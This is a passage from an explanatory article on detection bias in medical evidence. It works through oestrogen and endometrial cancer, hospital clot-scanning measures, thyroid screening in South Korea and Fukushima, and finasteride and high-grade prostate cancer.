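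With Ziel and Finkle's percentages, the odds ratio falls from 7.5 to about 6.0 if we assume that 10% of the cancer patients who took oestrogen started because of the tumour, and count them as non-users. If the share was 7 in 23, the ratio falls to about 3.7. These calculations probably overstate the correction because they leave the controls unchanged, and some controls may also have taken oestrogen for bleeding. At these rates, protopathic bias could explain a noticeable part of the association, but not all of it.

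Extra examinations also don't easily explain cancers found after many years of treatment. A tumour that was already bleeding when a woman began taking oestrogen would usually be diagnosed well before seven years had passed, but Ziel and Finkle found the highest risk among women who had taken it for seven years or more.

### How later evidence settled the question

Antunes and colleagues (1979), in *Endometrial cancer and estrogen use*, compared 451 cases with 888 controls. They found a sixfold risk among oestrogen users and a 15-fold risk among those who had taken it for more than five years. They concluded that neither faster diagnosis, confusion with hyperplasia, nor treatment of early symptoms could explain the association.

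The timing was especially hard to reconcile with detection bias. If bleeding merely leads doctors to cancers that are already there, the excess should appear soon after women start treatment and then shrink as doctors find those cancers. Weiss, Szekely and colleagues (1979), in *Endometrial Cancer in Relation to Patterns of Menopausal Estrogen Use*, found that current users' risk was only slightly raised in the first two years but reached 20 times that of non-users after about ten to 15 years. Hulka, Fowler and colleagues (1980), in *Estrogen and endometrial cancer*, found no increase before three and a half years of use. After that, white women had about four times the risk of non-users. Black women with cancer had used oestrogen no differently from the controls.

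Later studies found the same pattern. In a Swedish study summarised in Relias Media's *Continuous Combined Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy May Protect Against Endometrial Cancer*, Weiderpass and colleagues compared 709 patients with 3,368 controls. Women who had taken oestrogen alone for at least five years had more than six times the risk of non-users, and after ten years the risk was more than eight times as high. Mack and colleagues also found more risk at higher doses, as did McDonald and colleagues. However, higher doses might also cause more bleeding, so a dose effect is less useful for judging detection bias than the slow rise in risk.

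Cancer rates after women stopped taking oestrogen were more informative. The drug could no longer make them bleed, and if earlier examinations had merely brought their diagnoses forward, they should have had fewer cancers than other women for a while. Weiss and colleagues found that their risk fell within several years but stayed above that of non-users through the first decade. Shapiro and colleagues (1985), in *Risk of localized and widespread endometrial cancer*, found a raised risk more than ten years after women had stopped, but Hulka and colleagues found that it returned to normal after two years. The findings differ on how long the excess lasts, but none of the studies reported the shortage of later cancers that earlier diagnosis would produce.

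Shapiro and colleagues also separated early cancers from advanced ones. Extra examinations should mostly add early cancers and, by catching tumours sooner, reduce the number of advanced ones. Among women who had taken oestrogen for at least a year, the rate ratio was 5.2 for early cancers and 3.1 for advanced cancers (stages III and IV; 95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.4). Antunes and colleagues had found a fourfold risk of advanced cancer, but with a wide confidence interval. In North Carolina, the excess was mostly in early, low-grade tumours, and Hulka and colleagues thought that closer medical surveillance might be one reason.

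National trends were consistent with both explanations. Lucas notes that several studies found fewer endometrial cancers after doctors prescribed less oestrogen in the late 1970s. This could be because oestrogen causes the cancer, or because less oestrogen meant less bleeding and so fewer examinations to detect it. Deaths from the disease had not risen while diagnoses were increasing, which is consistent with Horwitz and Feinstein's explanation. But a real increase in these cancers could also have added few deaths, because more than 90% of patients with oestrogen-related tumours survived for five years.

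A randomised trial could remove the difference in examination. In the 1990s, the American PEPI trial took scheduled biopsies of the womb lining from all participants, whether or not they bled. Over three years, about 62% of the women on oestrogen alone developed hyperplasia, against about 2% of those on placebo. Hyperplasia isn't cancer, but Lucas describes earlier studies in which 10% to 20% of patients with one form of it developed cancer over ten or more years of follow-up. The trial showed that oestrogen changes the womb lining even when all women are examined equally. This result, together with the evidence on long-term use and advanced cancers, leaves little doubt that oestrogen taken alone causes endometrial cancer.

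### How much of the association was artefact?

Nobody has established exactly how much of the link was due to extra examinations. Bleeding probably did lead to the discovery of some early cancers, and some women took oestrogen because of a tumour they already had. Extra examinations would have inflated Shapiro and colleagues' ratio for early cancers by a factor of about 1.7 (5.2 divided by 3.1) if their ratio for advanced cancers was free of detection bias and examinations explained the whole difference between the two. This factor is a rough indication at best, because the confidence intervals overlap, oestrogen may cause more slow-growing tumours than aggressive ones, and extra examinations may have lowered the ratio for advanced cancers by catching some of them early. It is still far smaller than the sevenfold reduction that Horwitz and Feinstein obtained by changing the sample.

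Their correction went wrong because it ensured that the women in both groups had been examined, but not that they had been examined for similar reasons. Hulka and colleagues could see this because they made the comparison with and without the correction and had a record of what had brought each woman to the hospital. Without that record, the D&C controls would have looked like the fairer comparison, since every woman in both groups had had her womb examined.

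## When do more recorded cases mean only more screening?

There were probably too few hidden womb cancers for extra examinations to explain the link with oestrogen. Other harms have many more hidden cases. Suppose that in every 1,000 people, 5 have a disease with symptoms that make them see a doctor, and another 45 have it without knowing. A region that tests only people with symptoms records 5 cases per 1,000. A region that also tests a fifth of everyone else records 14, and one that tests everybody records 50. If only one person in 1,000 had the silent form, testing everybody would raise the count from 5 to 6.

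Tancredi and colleagues list thyroid, prostate, breast and kidney cancer and melanoma as "scrutiny-dependent", meaning the number of diagnoses depends heavily on how hard doctors look. Prostate cancer diagnoses in the United States rose sharply in the early 1990s, after doctors began screening with a blood test, and fell after a 2012 recommendation against routine screening. Deaths did not follow the same course, but someone who saw only the diagnoses might have suspected a carcinogen.

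### Hospitals that scan more

Many blood clots after surgery also cause no symptoms and go undetected unless a scan finds them. Bilimoria and colleagues counted recorded clots using bills sent to Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. The bills covered 954,926 surgical discharges from 2,786 hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients, while the quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots per 1,000.

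By the 1/s limit, better detection alone could produce this gap only if the hospitals that scanned least missed at least 63% of their patients' clots. That is plausible, because when trauma patients were scanned weekly, nobody had suspected 86% of the clots found.

A higher true clot rate could also lead to more scans, because doctors would see more swollen legs. But the hospitals in the lowest quarter did about six scans for each clot they recorded. At that rate, 13.5 clots would mean about 86 scans, roughly half the number the top quarter did. A higher true clot rate could therefore explain some of the extra scanning, but probably not all of it.

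Bilimoria and colleagues also gave each hospital a quality score based on its size, accreditations and quality programmes. Hospitals in the top quarter gave the recommended preventive care slightly more often than those in the bottom quarter (95.5% against 93.3%), but they also recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 patients against 4.8).

The difference in preventive care was too small to affect clot rates much. White, Lefebvre and colleagues (2021), in *Measure Justification Form*, a draft proposal for a new clot measure, estimate that appropriate preventive treatment roughly halves the number of clots. If so, a 2.2-percentage-point increase in its use would lower the clot rate by about 2%. But the better hospitals recorded a third more clots, so something else must have raised their figures.

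Extra scanning could explain that, but so could sicker patients, whom large hospitals tend to attract. Bilimoria and colleagues adjusted for patients' risk using billing data, which critics doubted were good enough. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, therefore repeated the comparison with detailed clinical data from 208 hospitals. The clot rate still rose with scanning, from 1.13% in the quarter of hospitals that scanned least to 1.92% in the quarter that scanned most, and no other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with the clot rate.

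The ratio in the clinical data was 1.7, compared with 2.7 in the billing data. Poor risk adjustment may have exaggerated the ratio in the billing data, although the two studies also covered different hospitals and identified clots differently. Even the clinical data can't fully separate extra scanning from extra illness, because doctors decide whom to scan partly by how ill a patient seems.

### What happened to the quality measure

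American hospitals can lose money over their clot counts. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rating hospital quality means asking the right questions* (2011) reports that Maryland regulators asked the Johns Hopkins hospital why it had the state's highest rate of deep-vein clots. Hospital officials concluded that the likely reason was the hospital's practice of regularly scanning high-risk patients with ultrasound before any symptoms appeared.

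Medicare later began cutting payments by 1% to the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores for harms acquired in hospital. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that 67% of the hospitals with the highest quality score (37 of 55) had been penalised, compared with 13% of those with the lowest (53 of 422). The researchers suggested surveillance bias as one explanation. Clots could account for only part of the pattern, because the penalty also depends on other harms, including infections.

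It is harder to say how many hospitals the clot measure misjudged. Chung, Ju and colleagues (2015) took up this question in *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure* and thought researchers had neglected it. Answering it requires estimating how each hospital would have ranked if all of them had scanned patients in the same way, which can't be done from the recorded clots alone.

In 2014 Medicare data from 3,203 hospitals, removing the clot measure from the composite safety score improved the result for 17.1% and worsened it for 20.8%. Major teaching hospitals and those with sicker patients were more likely to get a better score. The measure therefore affected the scores of nearly 40% of hospitals, though not all of those scores were necessarily wrong.

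The measure is still in use despite the criticism. Held (2019) describes it as part of the composite score that affects Medicare payments, and that composite is still listed in the *Hospital-Acquired Condition (HAC) Reduction Program Fiscal Year 2026 Fact Sheet* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. CMS's latest annual payment rule, summarised in *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), leaves the penalty programme unchanged.

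The same rule adds a second clot measure, based on electronic health records, to a separate programme that pays hospitals for reporting data. The new measure will count from the 2030 payment year, when CMS will also drop two measures of whether hospitals gave treatment to prevent clots. Those two did not depend on how many clots anyone found.

The new measure in White and colleagues' 2021 draft counts a clot only if staff scanned the patient and then treated them or recorded a diagnosis. Requiring a scan should reduce false entries, but a hospital that never scanned would have a count of zero. White and colleagues also cite a study in which clots became 35% less common after Medicare stopped paying hospitals for those acquired in their care. They take this as evidence that financial penalties can improve safety, but hospitals could have produced the same fall in recorded clots by scanning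 fewer patients.

More scanning can make a hospital look better or worse, depending on when patients are scanned. The existing measure excludes clots that staff document as present on admission, so finding a clot on the first day can keep it out of the count, while finding it a week later can add it. *The role of early venous duplex screening in improving patient safety indicator-12* (Surti, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,498 surgical patients at a Los Angeles hospital who had a scan within 48 hours of admission, 10.6% of whom already had a deep-vein clot. The share among all surgical patients is probably lower, because doctors had often ordered the scan for swelling or a previous clot.

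### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

In 1999 South Korea began a national screening programme for several common cancers. It did not include thyroid cancer, but clinics offered an ultrasound scan of the neck as a cheap extra. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) reported that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993. Doctors diagnosed more than 40,000 people in 2011, but only about 400 a year died of the disease, and the death rate had barely changed.

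Almost all the additional cancers were papillary, a type that often grows slowly or not at all. Pathologists find small papillary cancers in roughly a tenth to a third of adults who died of other causes, depending on how finely they slice the thyroid. If the same was true of South Korea's roughly 40 million adults, between 4 and 13 million of them had such a tumour, and the diagnoses made in 2011 would account for at most 1% of those people.

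A real increase of roughly 15-fold in thyroid cancer is unlikely, because early surgery would have had to offset it almost exactly, year after year, to keep deaths steady. A real increase of perhaps 20% could have gone unnoticed if treatment improved by a similar amount.

Other evidence pointed to screening. Regions of South Korea where more people had scans had more thyroid cancer diagnoses. In 2014 a group of doctors campaigned publicly against thyroid screening, and Ahn and Welch reported the following year that thyroid operations had fallen by about a third. People can stop having scans within months, whereas a cause of cancer in food or the environment would be unlikely to lose its effect that quickly.

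Thyroid cancer diagnoses rose in South Korea alongside anything else that spread there in those years, so a comparison over time could have made almost any new product look carcinogenic. Comparing men with women can mislead in a similar way. Tancredi and colleagues note that thyroid cancer is more common in women, which could be an effect of oestrogen, but women may also have their thyroids checked more often.

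### Children screened after the Fukushima accident

Thyroid screening in Fukushima, unlike in South Korea, was prompted by a suspected cause of cancer, radioactive iodine. The iodine collects in the thyroid, and thousands of people exposed to it as children after the 1986 Chernobyl accident later developed thyroid cancer. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the prefecture offered ultrasound scans to everyone who was 18 or younger at the time. In the first round, doctors scanned about 300,000 of them and found 116 confirmed or suspected cancers, or roughly 390 per million.

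Tsuda, Tokinobu and colleagues (2016), in *Thyroid Cancer Detection by Ultrasound Among Residents Ages 18 Years and Younger in Fukushima*, argued that radiation had contributed to the thyroid cancers. In the district with the highest rate, 605 per million of those scanned had cancer. They assumed that these cancers had built up over four years, which gives about 150 per million a year, or 50 times the usual Japanese rate of about 3 per million.

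This ratio compares scanned children with children who mostly saw a doctor because of symptoms. It also depends on the assumption that the tumours built up over four years. If they had built up over ten, the ratio would be 20. No choice of period would make the comparison fair for tumours that would never have caused symptoms, because the usual rate includes hardly any of them.

A better comparison is with unexposed children who had the same scans. Hayashida and colleagues scanned 4,365 children in three distant prefectures, Aomori, Yamanashi and Nagasaki, and follow-up confirmed one cancer. That is about 230 per million, the same order of magnitude as the Fukushima figure and far above the usual rate. But with a single case, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 1,280 per million. The result makes it more plausible that screening explains most of the excess, but it can't exclude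 a contribution from radiation.

Investigators can avoid the difference in screening by comparing more and less contaminated parts of Fukushima. Tsuda and colleagues found that cancer was 2.6 times as common in the district with the highest rate as in their reference district (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 7.0). Ohira and colleagues (2016) instead grouped residents by external radiation dose and found an odds ratio of 1.49 between the highest and lowest groups, with an interval from 0.36 to 6.23. Both intervals include both no effect and a doubling of risk. Doctors also scanned residents of the most contaminated municipalities first, so the time between the accident and the scan differed between areas.

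Dose estimates favour the screening explanation. In a report published in 2021, the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation judged the doses too low to cause a detectable increase in thyroid cancer and attributed the excess cases to sensitive screening. Those who suspect radiation reply that officials directly measured the thyroids of only about 1,100 children in the weeks after the accident, so estimates for everyone else rely largely on models. But the models would have to be badly wrong for the doses to approach the high doses at Chernobyl.

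Age and timing also count against radiation as the main cause. At Chernobyl, the excess became clear after about four years, and the risk was greatest for those exposed as small children. At Fukushima, doctors found cancers within the first two years, mostly in people who had been teenagers at the time. Thyroid cancer normally becomes more common through the teenage years, so a search for existing tumours would produce this pattern.

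In the second round of scans, which began in 2014, doctors found about 70 more confirmed or suspected cancers, mostly in young people whose first scan had shown nothing that needed further tests. These cases are harder to explain by screening alone, because the first round should already have found most tumours that were large enough to see. But more tumours reach that size as children grow older, and since nobody scanned a large unexposed group twice in the same way, it is difficult to say how many new cancers the second round should have found.

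Screening probably explains most of the excess cancers in Fukushima, because the radiation doses were low and so many of the cancers appeared early and in teenagers. Comparisons within the prefecture are too imprecise to rule out a small effect of radiation.

### How far can deaths settle the question?

In South Korea, the strongest evidence came from comparing diagnoses with deaths, a hard outcome that is noticed even with little screening. Deaths from a harm should eventually increase if the harm is really becoming more common, but not if only screening has increased.

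Checking whether deaths rise along with recorded cases works only if the disease causes enough deaths for a change to show. Thyroid cancer very rarely kills children or teenagers, so even a large real increase in cases at Fukushima might not have caused a single additional death by now. Deaths from papillary thyroid cancer can also come decades after diagnosis, so a flat death rate in the first ten years after a possible cause appears is weak evidence that it is harmless.

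Better treatment can keep deaths from rising even when a disease becomes more common. Tancredi and colleagues report that melanoma diagnoses have risen in many countries while deaths have stayed level or fallen, and they think new drugs for advanced melanoma probably explain the trend in deaths. More frequent skin checks would explain this pattern, but so would a real increase in melanoma combined with better treatment. The same problem arises with blood clots, because finding a clot early lets doctors treat it before it kills, as Johns Hopkins surgeon Elliott Haut told Johns Hopkins Medicine. A hospital that scans a lot could therefore record more clots but fewer deaths from them, even if its patients really did have more clots.

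The number of deaths recorded for a disease also depends on someone's judgment of what each person died of. A doctor who knows that a patient had thyroid cancer may name it as the cause of an otherwise unexplained death, so extra diagnoses can raise the recorded death rate from that cancer. Doctors can also miss the cause. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a review of autopsies on intensive-care patients, in which 28% of the autopsies revealed at least one misdiagnosis. Clots in the lungs were among the leading potentially fatal conditions that doctors had missed. A hospital that rarely scans for clots may therefore record fewer clots and fewer deaths from them.

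Counting deaths from any cause removes the need to judge what caused each one, but it can hide the effect. South Korea had about 257,000 deaths in 2011, so doubling the 400 from thyroid cancer would have raised the total by less than 0.2%, too little to distinguish from normal yearly variation. Tancredi and colleagues suggest tracking advanced cancers as well as deaths, much as Shapiro and colleagues did for womb cancer. There are more advanced cancers than deaths, but screening can lower their number too.

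## Can detection bias arise in a randomised trial?

In most of the studies described so far, the groups could have differed in their true risk as well as in how closely doctors examined them. For example, hospitals that scan more may have sicker patients. Randomly assigning a drug removes this confounding, because the two groups then start with the same risk, apart from chance differences. In a causal diagram, random assignment deletes every arrow into the feature (here, the drug) but leaves the arrows out of it. One of those may lead to a symptom or test result that makes harm easier to find.

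Many trials are also blinded, so that patients and doctors don't know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. Blinding removes a difference in detection only if the difference comes from knowing who took the drug. It would help with Núñez and Matthews's blood thinner, because doctors watch the treated patients more closely only if they know who those patients are. If a drug causes bleeding, though, a woman who bleeds will see her doctor whether or not either of them knows what she took, so blinding would not help.

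### More dangerous cancers on a drug that prevents cancer

Finasteride blocks the production of a hormone that makes the prostate grow, and doctors prescribe it for enlarged prostates. In 1993 American researchers began the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial to test whether the drug also prevents prostate cancer. They randomly assigned 18,882 men aged 55 or older to take finasteride or a placebo for seven years. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial (PCPT)*, neither the men nor their trial doctors knew who was taking which pill.

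Every year, doctors felt each man's prostate through the rectum and measured his PSA, a substance the prostate releases into the blood. If either result was suspicious, they recommended a biopsy, which usually took six samples with a needle. After seven years, they offered a biopsy to every man who had not yet been diagnosed with prostate cancer.

Pathologists grade prostate cancer with the Gleason score, which runs from 2 to 10 and rises as the tissue looks more abnormal. The trial counted scores of 7 or more as high-grade. *The Influence of Finasteride on the Development of Prostate Cancer* (Thompson, Goodman and colleagues, 2003) reported fewer cancers on finasteride but more high-grade ones. *Finasteride Does Not Increase the Risk of High-grade Prostate Cancer* (Redman, Tangen and colleagues) later used a slightly larger set of the trial's data. Among men with a known result, 22.9% of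 the placebo group had cancer, including 4.8% with high-grade cancer, compared with 16.6% and 5.8% of the finasteride group. The drug appeared to prevent more than a quarter of prostate cancers but to increase high-grade cancers, which are more dangerous, by about a fifth.

### How finasteride makes cancer easier to find

Finasteride shrinks the prostate, so six needle samples cover a larger share of it. This is the reverse of the problem with biopsies in obese men. Many tumours also contain both low-grade and high-grade tissue, and denser sampling is more likely to hit the high-grade part.

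The drug also roughly halves PSA. The investigators therefore multiplied the readings of men on finasteride by 2, and later by 2.3, so that similar numbers in each group would be sent for biopsy. This corrected for the lower readings, but finasteride had also made PSA better at distinguishing men with cancer from men without it. *Effect of finasteride on the sensitivity of PSA for detecting prostate cancer*, by Thompson, Chi and colleagues, measured how often a randomly chosen man with cancer had a higher PSA than a randomly chosen man without it. This happened 76% of the time on finasteride and 68% on placebo. When men with high-grade cancer were compared with all other men, the figures were 84% and 78%. This is probably because benign prostate growth also raises PSA, and finasteride reduces that growth.

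Digital rectal examination also detected a larger share of cancers in men taking finasteride, 21.3% compared with 16.7% in men taking placebo (Thompson, Tangen and colleagues, 2007, *Finasteride improves the sensitivity of digital rectal examination for prostate cancer detection*).

Lacy and Kyprianou (2014) point out in *A tale of two trials* that, despite the PSA correction, doctors recommended biopsies for 24.8% of the placebo group and only 22.5% of the finasteride group. This difference worked in the opposite direction, because it would have added cancers to the placebo count.

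Blinding could not prevent any of this, because the drug had changed the prostate and the blood test themselves.

### Biopsies for everyone at a fixed time

If investigators examine everyone on a fixed date, the feature can't influence who is examined or when. The PEPI trial of oestrogen relied on fixed examinations of this kind. In the finasteride trial, the final biopsies were meant to find cancers that the PSA test and rectal examination had missed in either group.

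The scheduled biopsies at the end of the trial still found more tumours with Gleason scores of 8 to 10 on finasteride, whatever the PSA result. About 56% of the trial's cancers came from these biopsies, according to *The Risks and Benefits of 5α-Reductase Inhibitors* (Theoret, Ning and colleagues, 2011), an article by staff of the American drug regulator, the FDA. If a better blood test had only brought diagnoses forward, the final biopsies should have found fewer such tumours on finasteride, since doctors would already have caught them. So the change in PSA can't be the whole explanation. But the final biopsies were also more sensitive on finasteride, because the needle was sampling a smaller prostate.

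Many men also never had the final biopsy. Redman and colleagues counted 15,990 men who could have completed seven years before the trial ended early, and 10,182 of them (64%) had either a cancer diagnosis or a final biopsy. Lacy and Kyprianou report that 25.4% of the finasteride group and 22.8% of the placebo group declined the biopsy.

Redman and colleagues tried to correct for the missing results with the same inverse weighting as in the chatbot example. They estimated each man's chance of having a known result from factors including his age, race, family history, PSA and earlier biopsies. The results are in the first four rows of the table.

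| | Placebo | Finasteride | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, recorded | 22.9% | 16.6% | 0.72 |
| High-grade cancers, recorded | 4.8% | 5.8% | 1.21 |
| All cancers, adjusted for missing results | 21.1% | 14.7% | 0.70 |
| High-grade cancers, adjusted for missing results | 4.2% | 4.8% | 1.14 |
| High-grade cancers, estimated from removed prostates | 8.2% | 6.0% | 0.73 |

The adjusted ratio for high-grade cancer is 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.35, which is compatible with both no effect and the original excess. The method assumes that the recorded characteristics explain why cancer risk differed between men with and without results. Nobody can verify this without the missing results.

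### Checking biopsies against removed prostates

Some men with cancer had their prostates surgically removed, which let a pathologist examine much more tissue than a needle can collect. In *Finasteride and High-Grade Prostate Cancer in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial*, Lucia, Epstein and colleagues used these prostates to measure how often the biopsy had graded the cancer correctly. Among men whose removed prostates contained high-grade cancer, the biopsy had shown it in 62 of 89 on finasteride (69.7%) and 53 of 105 on placebo (50.5%). The pathologist did not know which men had taken the drug.

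That is a sensitivity ratio of 1.38, more than enough to turn no effect into the recorded ratio of 1.21.

Lucia and colleagues noticed a result that seemed to contradict this. If biopsies missed more high-grade cancer on placebo, then among patients whose biopsies had looked low-grade, a larger share of the placebo group should have been upgraded after surgery. But the shares were similar, at 25.7% on placebo and 23.9% on finasteride. Lucia and colleagues argued that upgrading rates also depend on how common high-grade cancer is among the patients.

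Their figures show how this could happen. Of the 202 placebo patients with low-grade biopsies, 150 really had low-grade cancer and 52 had high-grade cancer that the biopsy had missed. Suppose finasteride prevented a third of those 150 low-grade cancers and none of the 105 high-grade ones, and that biopsies missed 30% of the high-grade ones instead of half. That would leave 100 low-grade cancers and about 32 missed high-grade ones, an upgrading rate of 24%. Better detection would therefore produce similar upgrading rates if the drug also prevented low-grade cancer.

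Redman and colleagues used 500 removed prostates to estimate what surgery would have shown in all 2,017 men with cancer. After weighting, about 39% of cancers on placebo and 41% on finasteride were high-grade. Multiplying these shares by the adjusted rates for all cancers gives the last row of the table, 8.2% on placebo and 6.0% on finasteride. Both are higher than the biopsy figures because surgery reveals high-grade tissue that biopsy missed. On this estimate, finasteride reduced high-grade cancer by 27%, with a confidence interval from 4% to 44%.

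This reversal is based on data from a quarter of the men with cancer, who were younger than the rest and more likely to have had a suspicious PSA or rectal examination. It also leaves out tumours that biopsies missed altogether, because surgeons had no reason to remove a prostate in which nobody had found cancer. Redman and colleagues therefore calculated the true rates of high-grade cancer that different biopsy sensitivities would imply. If biopsies found 80% of high-grade cancers on finasteride and 70% on placebo, the adjusted rates of 4.8% and 4.2% would both correspond to a true rate of 6%.

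A drug that changes hormone levels might also make low-grade tumours look high-grade, which would reduce the specificity of grading. To test this, three pathologists examined tumours with Gleason scores of 8 to 10 without knowing who had taken the drug. They found changes serious enough to affect the grade in 33.3% of tumours from men on finasteride and 32.7% from men on placebo, so this effect probably did not cause the excess of high-grade tumours.

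### Adjusting for the size of the prostate

Cohen, Liu and colleagues asked in *Detection bias due to the effect of finasteride on prostate volume* (2007) whether prostate size alone could explain the excess. The median prostate volume was 25.1 cubic centimetres on finasteride and 33.5 on placebo. They used only the placebo group to build a model that predicted high-grade diagnoses from prostate size, the number of needle samples and the men's characteristics at the start. The odds of a high-grade diagnosis fell by 19% for every additional 10 cubic centimetres of prostate volume.

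They then applied the model to the finasteride group. It predicted 239 high-grade cancers if the drug affected the count only through prostate size and sampling, and doctors had found 243. In a separate comparison of the two groups, adjusting for prostate size and the number of samples lowered the odds ratio for high-grade cancer from 1.27 to 1.03.

The match is close, but the model assumes that a prostate shrunk by finasteride is like one that was always small. Prostate size was also measured after the drug had changed it, so men in the two groups with prostates of the same size may have differed in other ways. Random assignment does not rule out those differences, and Cohen and colleagues advised caution for that reason.

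The timing of the excess fits their explanation. Lucia and colleagues note that the increase in high-grade cancer was visible in the first year, when prostates had already shrunk, and that the relative risk did not grow afterwards. The risk of womb cancer with oestrogen, by contrast, rose over years of use.

### A second trial and the regulator's warning

In June 2011 the FDA warned that finasteride and related drugs may increase the risk of high-grade prostate cancer. It had reviewed the finasteride trial together with REDUCE, a four-year trial of a similar drug, dutasteride, in 8,231 men at increased risk of prostate cancer. The FDA concentrated on cancers with Gleason scores of 8 to 10, which occurred in 1.8% of men on finasteride and 1.1% on placebo in the finasteride trial, and in 1% of men on dutasteride and 0.5% on placebo in REDUCE.

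In REDUCE, doctors took biopsies from the men after two and four years. These scheduled biopsies found 90% of the cancers, so PSA had little influence on who was diagnosed. But dutasteride, too, shrinks the prostate. Lacy and Kyprianou give average volumes after four years of 39.0 millilitres on the drug and 56.2 on placebo. REDUCE therefore makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out better detection, because a second trial with the same source of bias can produce the same false signal.

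In the last two years of REDUCE, doctors found 12 tumours with scores of 8 to 10 among patients on dutasteride and one among those on placebo. Lacy and Kyprianou suggest that this was partly because more placebo patients had been diagnosed in the first two years and had left the trial. If those patients had stayed and had another biopsy, some of their tumours might have been graded higher.

The FDA's stronger objection was that most of the re-analyses had combined scores of 7 with scores of 8 to 10. Lucia and colleagues counted 197 tumours with a score of 7 in the finasteride group and 193 in the placebo group, but 91 and 59 with scores of 8 to 10. When Theoret and colleagues repeated the adjustment for prostate size on scores of 8 to 10 alone, it did not explain the excess. By the 1/s limit, better detection could produce their ratio of 1.70 only if biopsies in the placebo group missed at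 least 41% of these tumours. That is possible with six needle samples, but nobody has measured it directly.

The removed prostates don't resolve this either. Of the graded prostates, 21 of 192 in the finasteride group and 11 of 272 in the placebo group had scores of 8 to 10. Biopsy had already found scores in that range in nearly equal shares of these, 14 of the 21 and 7 of the 11. Among men whose biopsies showed such scores, those on finasteride were more likely to have surgery, which exaggerates the difference. But weighting Lucia and colleagues' figures by biopsy grade still leaves a ratio of about 1.8 between the groups among men with a known result. This estimate relies on only 32 tumours and, like the rest of the surgical evidence, excludes cancers that biopsy missed.

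### Did more men die?

If finasteride caused dangerous cancers, more men taking it should eventually have died. The trial's designers had considered using prostate cancer deaths as the main outcome, but this would have required up to 100,000 men and 25 to 30 years of follow-up, according to The Cancer Letter's *20-year follow-up data are in*.

*Long-Term Survival of Participants in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial* (Thompson, Goodman and colleagues, 2013) follows the men for up to 18 years. After 15 years, 78.0% of the finasteride group and 78.2% of the placebo group were alive. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over the whole period, was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.08).

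The total number of deaths from any cause can hide an effect on deaths from one disease, as with thyroid cancer in South Korea. In later data, only 56 of the 2,979 deaths in the placebo group were from prostate cancer. Doubling those 56 deaths would have raised the total by less than 2%, which is well within the confidence interval from 2013.

The ASCO Post's *Long-Term Effects of Finasteride vs Placebo on Prostate Cancer Mortality* summarises the later data, which are more informative because they include causes of death. After a median of 18.4 years, 42 men in the finasteride group had died of prostate cancer, against 56 in the placebo group (hazard ratio 0.75, confidence interval 0.50 to 1.12). Among men whose tumours had scored 8 to 10 at diagnosis, 13 had died in the finasteride group and 11 in the placebo group, although the score was unknown for 37 of the 98 men who died of the disease.

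These figures make a large increase in lethal cancer unlikely. Better detection probably explains most of the excess in high-grade cancer as the trial defined it, because the mechanism is known and biopsies were measurably more sensitive in men taking finasteride. A small real increase in tumours with scores of 8 to 10 remains possible. The evidence that finasteride prevents high-grade cancer is weaker, since it depends on extrapolating from the men who had surgery.

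The FDA did not need proof that the excess was real to be cautious. Theoret and colleagues argued that healthy men who might never develop cancer should take a preventive drug only if there is high certainty about its benefits and risks. The warning was still on the label in 2019, according to *The Final Verdict on Finasteride* (2019), a statement by SWOG, the research group that ran the trial. SWOG considers the drug safe and effective for prevention.

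## How can detection bias be found and measured in existing records?

In the finasteride trial, removed prostates showed how often a biopsy had missed a dangerous cancer. Most records don't allow this check, so someone who has only diagnoses and dates must look for indirect signs that doctors examined one group more closely than another.

Wang and colleagues looked for such signs in the medical records of 228,392 people aged 55 or over. Of these, 137,374 were in UK Biobank, a British research cohort followed for an average of 13 years, and 91,018 were in All of Us, an American cohort followed for an average of under three years. They chose seven conditions that bring people to a doctor: type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, depression, urinary infection, kidney stones, a broken forearm and bleeding in the gut. High blood pressure is an established risk factor for dementia, but a broken forearm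 has little plausible connection with it.

In both cohorts, people with any of the seven conditions were diagnosed with dementia more often than people without it, with hazard ratios from 1.18 to 3.51. This would happen if any illness leads people to see a doctor, who may then notice their memory loss. Wang and colleagues could not rule out another explanation, that frail people are more prone to every illness, including dementia.

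### Comparison with people tested on a schedule

Testing people on a fixed schedule avoids most detection bias, so Wang and colleagues compared their results with published studies that they described as having assessed people this way. For diabetes, the hazard ratios for dementia were 1.94 and 2.43 in the records, against about 1.6 in a pooled analysis of 14 cohorts. For urinary infection, they were 1.85 and 2.32, against 1.13 in the comparison study. At face value, most of the link between urinary infection and dementia in the records came from detection.

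However, the benchmark for urinary infection has the same weakness, because it comes from a study that did not test anyone for dementia on a schedule. *Systemic and localized extra-central nervous system bacterial infections* (Mawanda, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) took dementia diagnoses from the medical records of 417,172 American veterans. Its ratio could be lower for other reasons. The study included only veterans who had visited a clinic at least every two years, and adjusting for other illnesses and personal characteristics lowered the ratio from 1.44 to 1.13. It also ignored infections in the two years before a dementia diagnosis. This removes the period when detection bias is probably strongest, but it could make the ratio too low if recent infections still counted for veterans without dementia. In a further analysis of veterans whose first infection was urinary, the ratio was 1.51.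 The ratio of 1.13 is therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias.

Some studies of pneumonia tested people directly and found higher ratios than the veterans' records, although detection bias should make the ratio higher in records. The review *Common Bacterial Infections and Risk of Dementia or Cognitive Decline* (Muzambi, Bhaskaran and colleagues, 2020) lists two cohorts in which investigators tested participants' mental abilities. The ratios were 1.57 and 1.9, compared with 1.10 in the veterans' records. But the two cohorts counted only pneumonia that put people in hospital, while the veterans' records also included milder cases. Comparing records with scheduled tests works only if the studies are otherwise similar.

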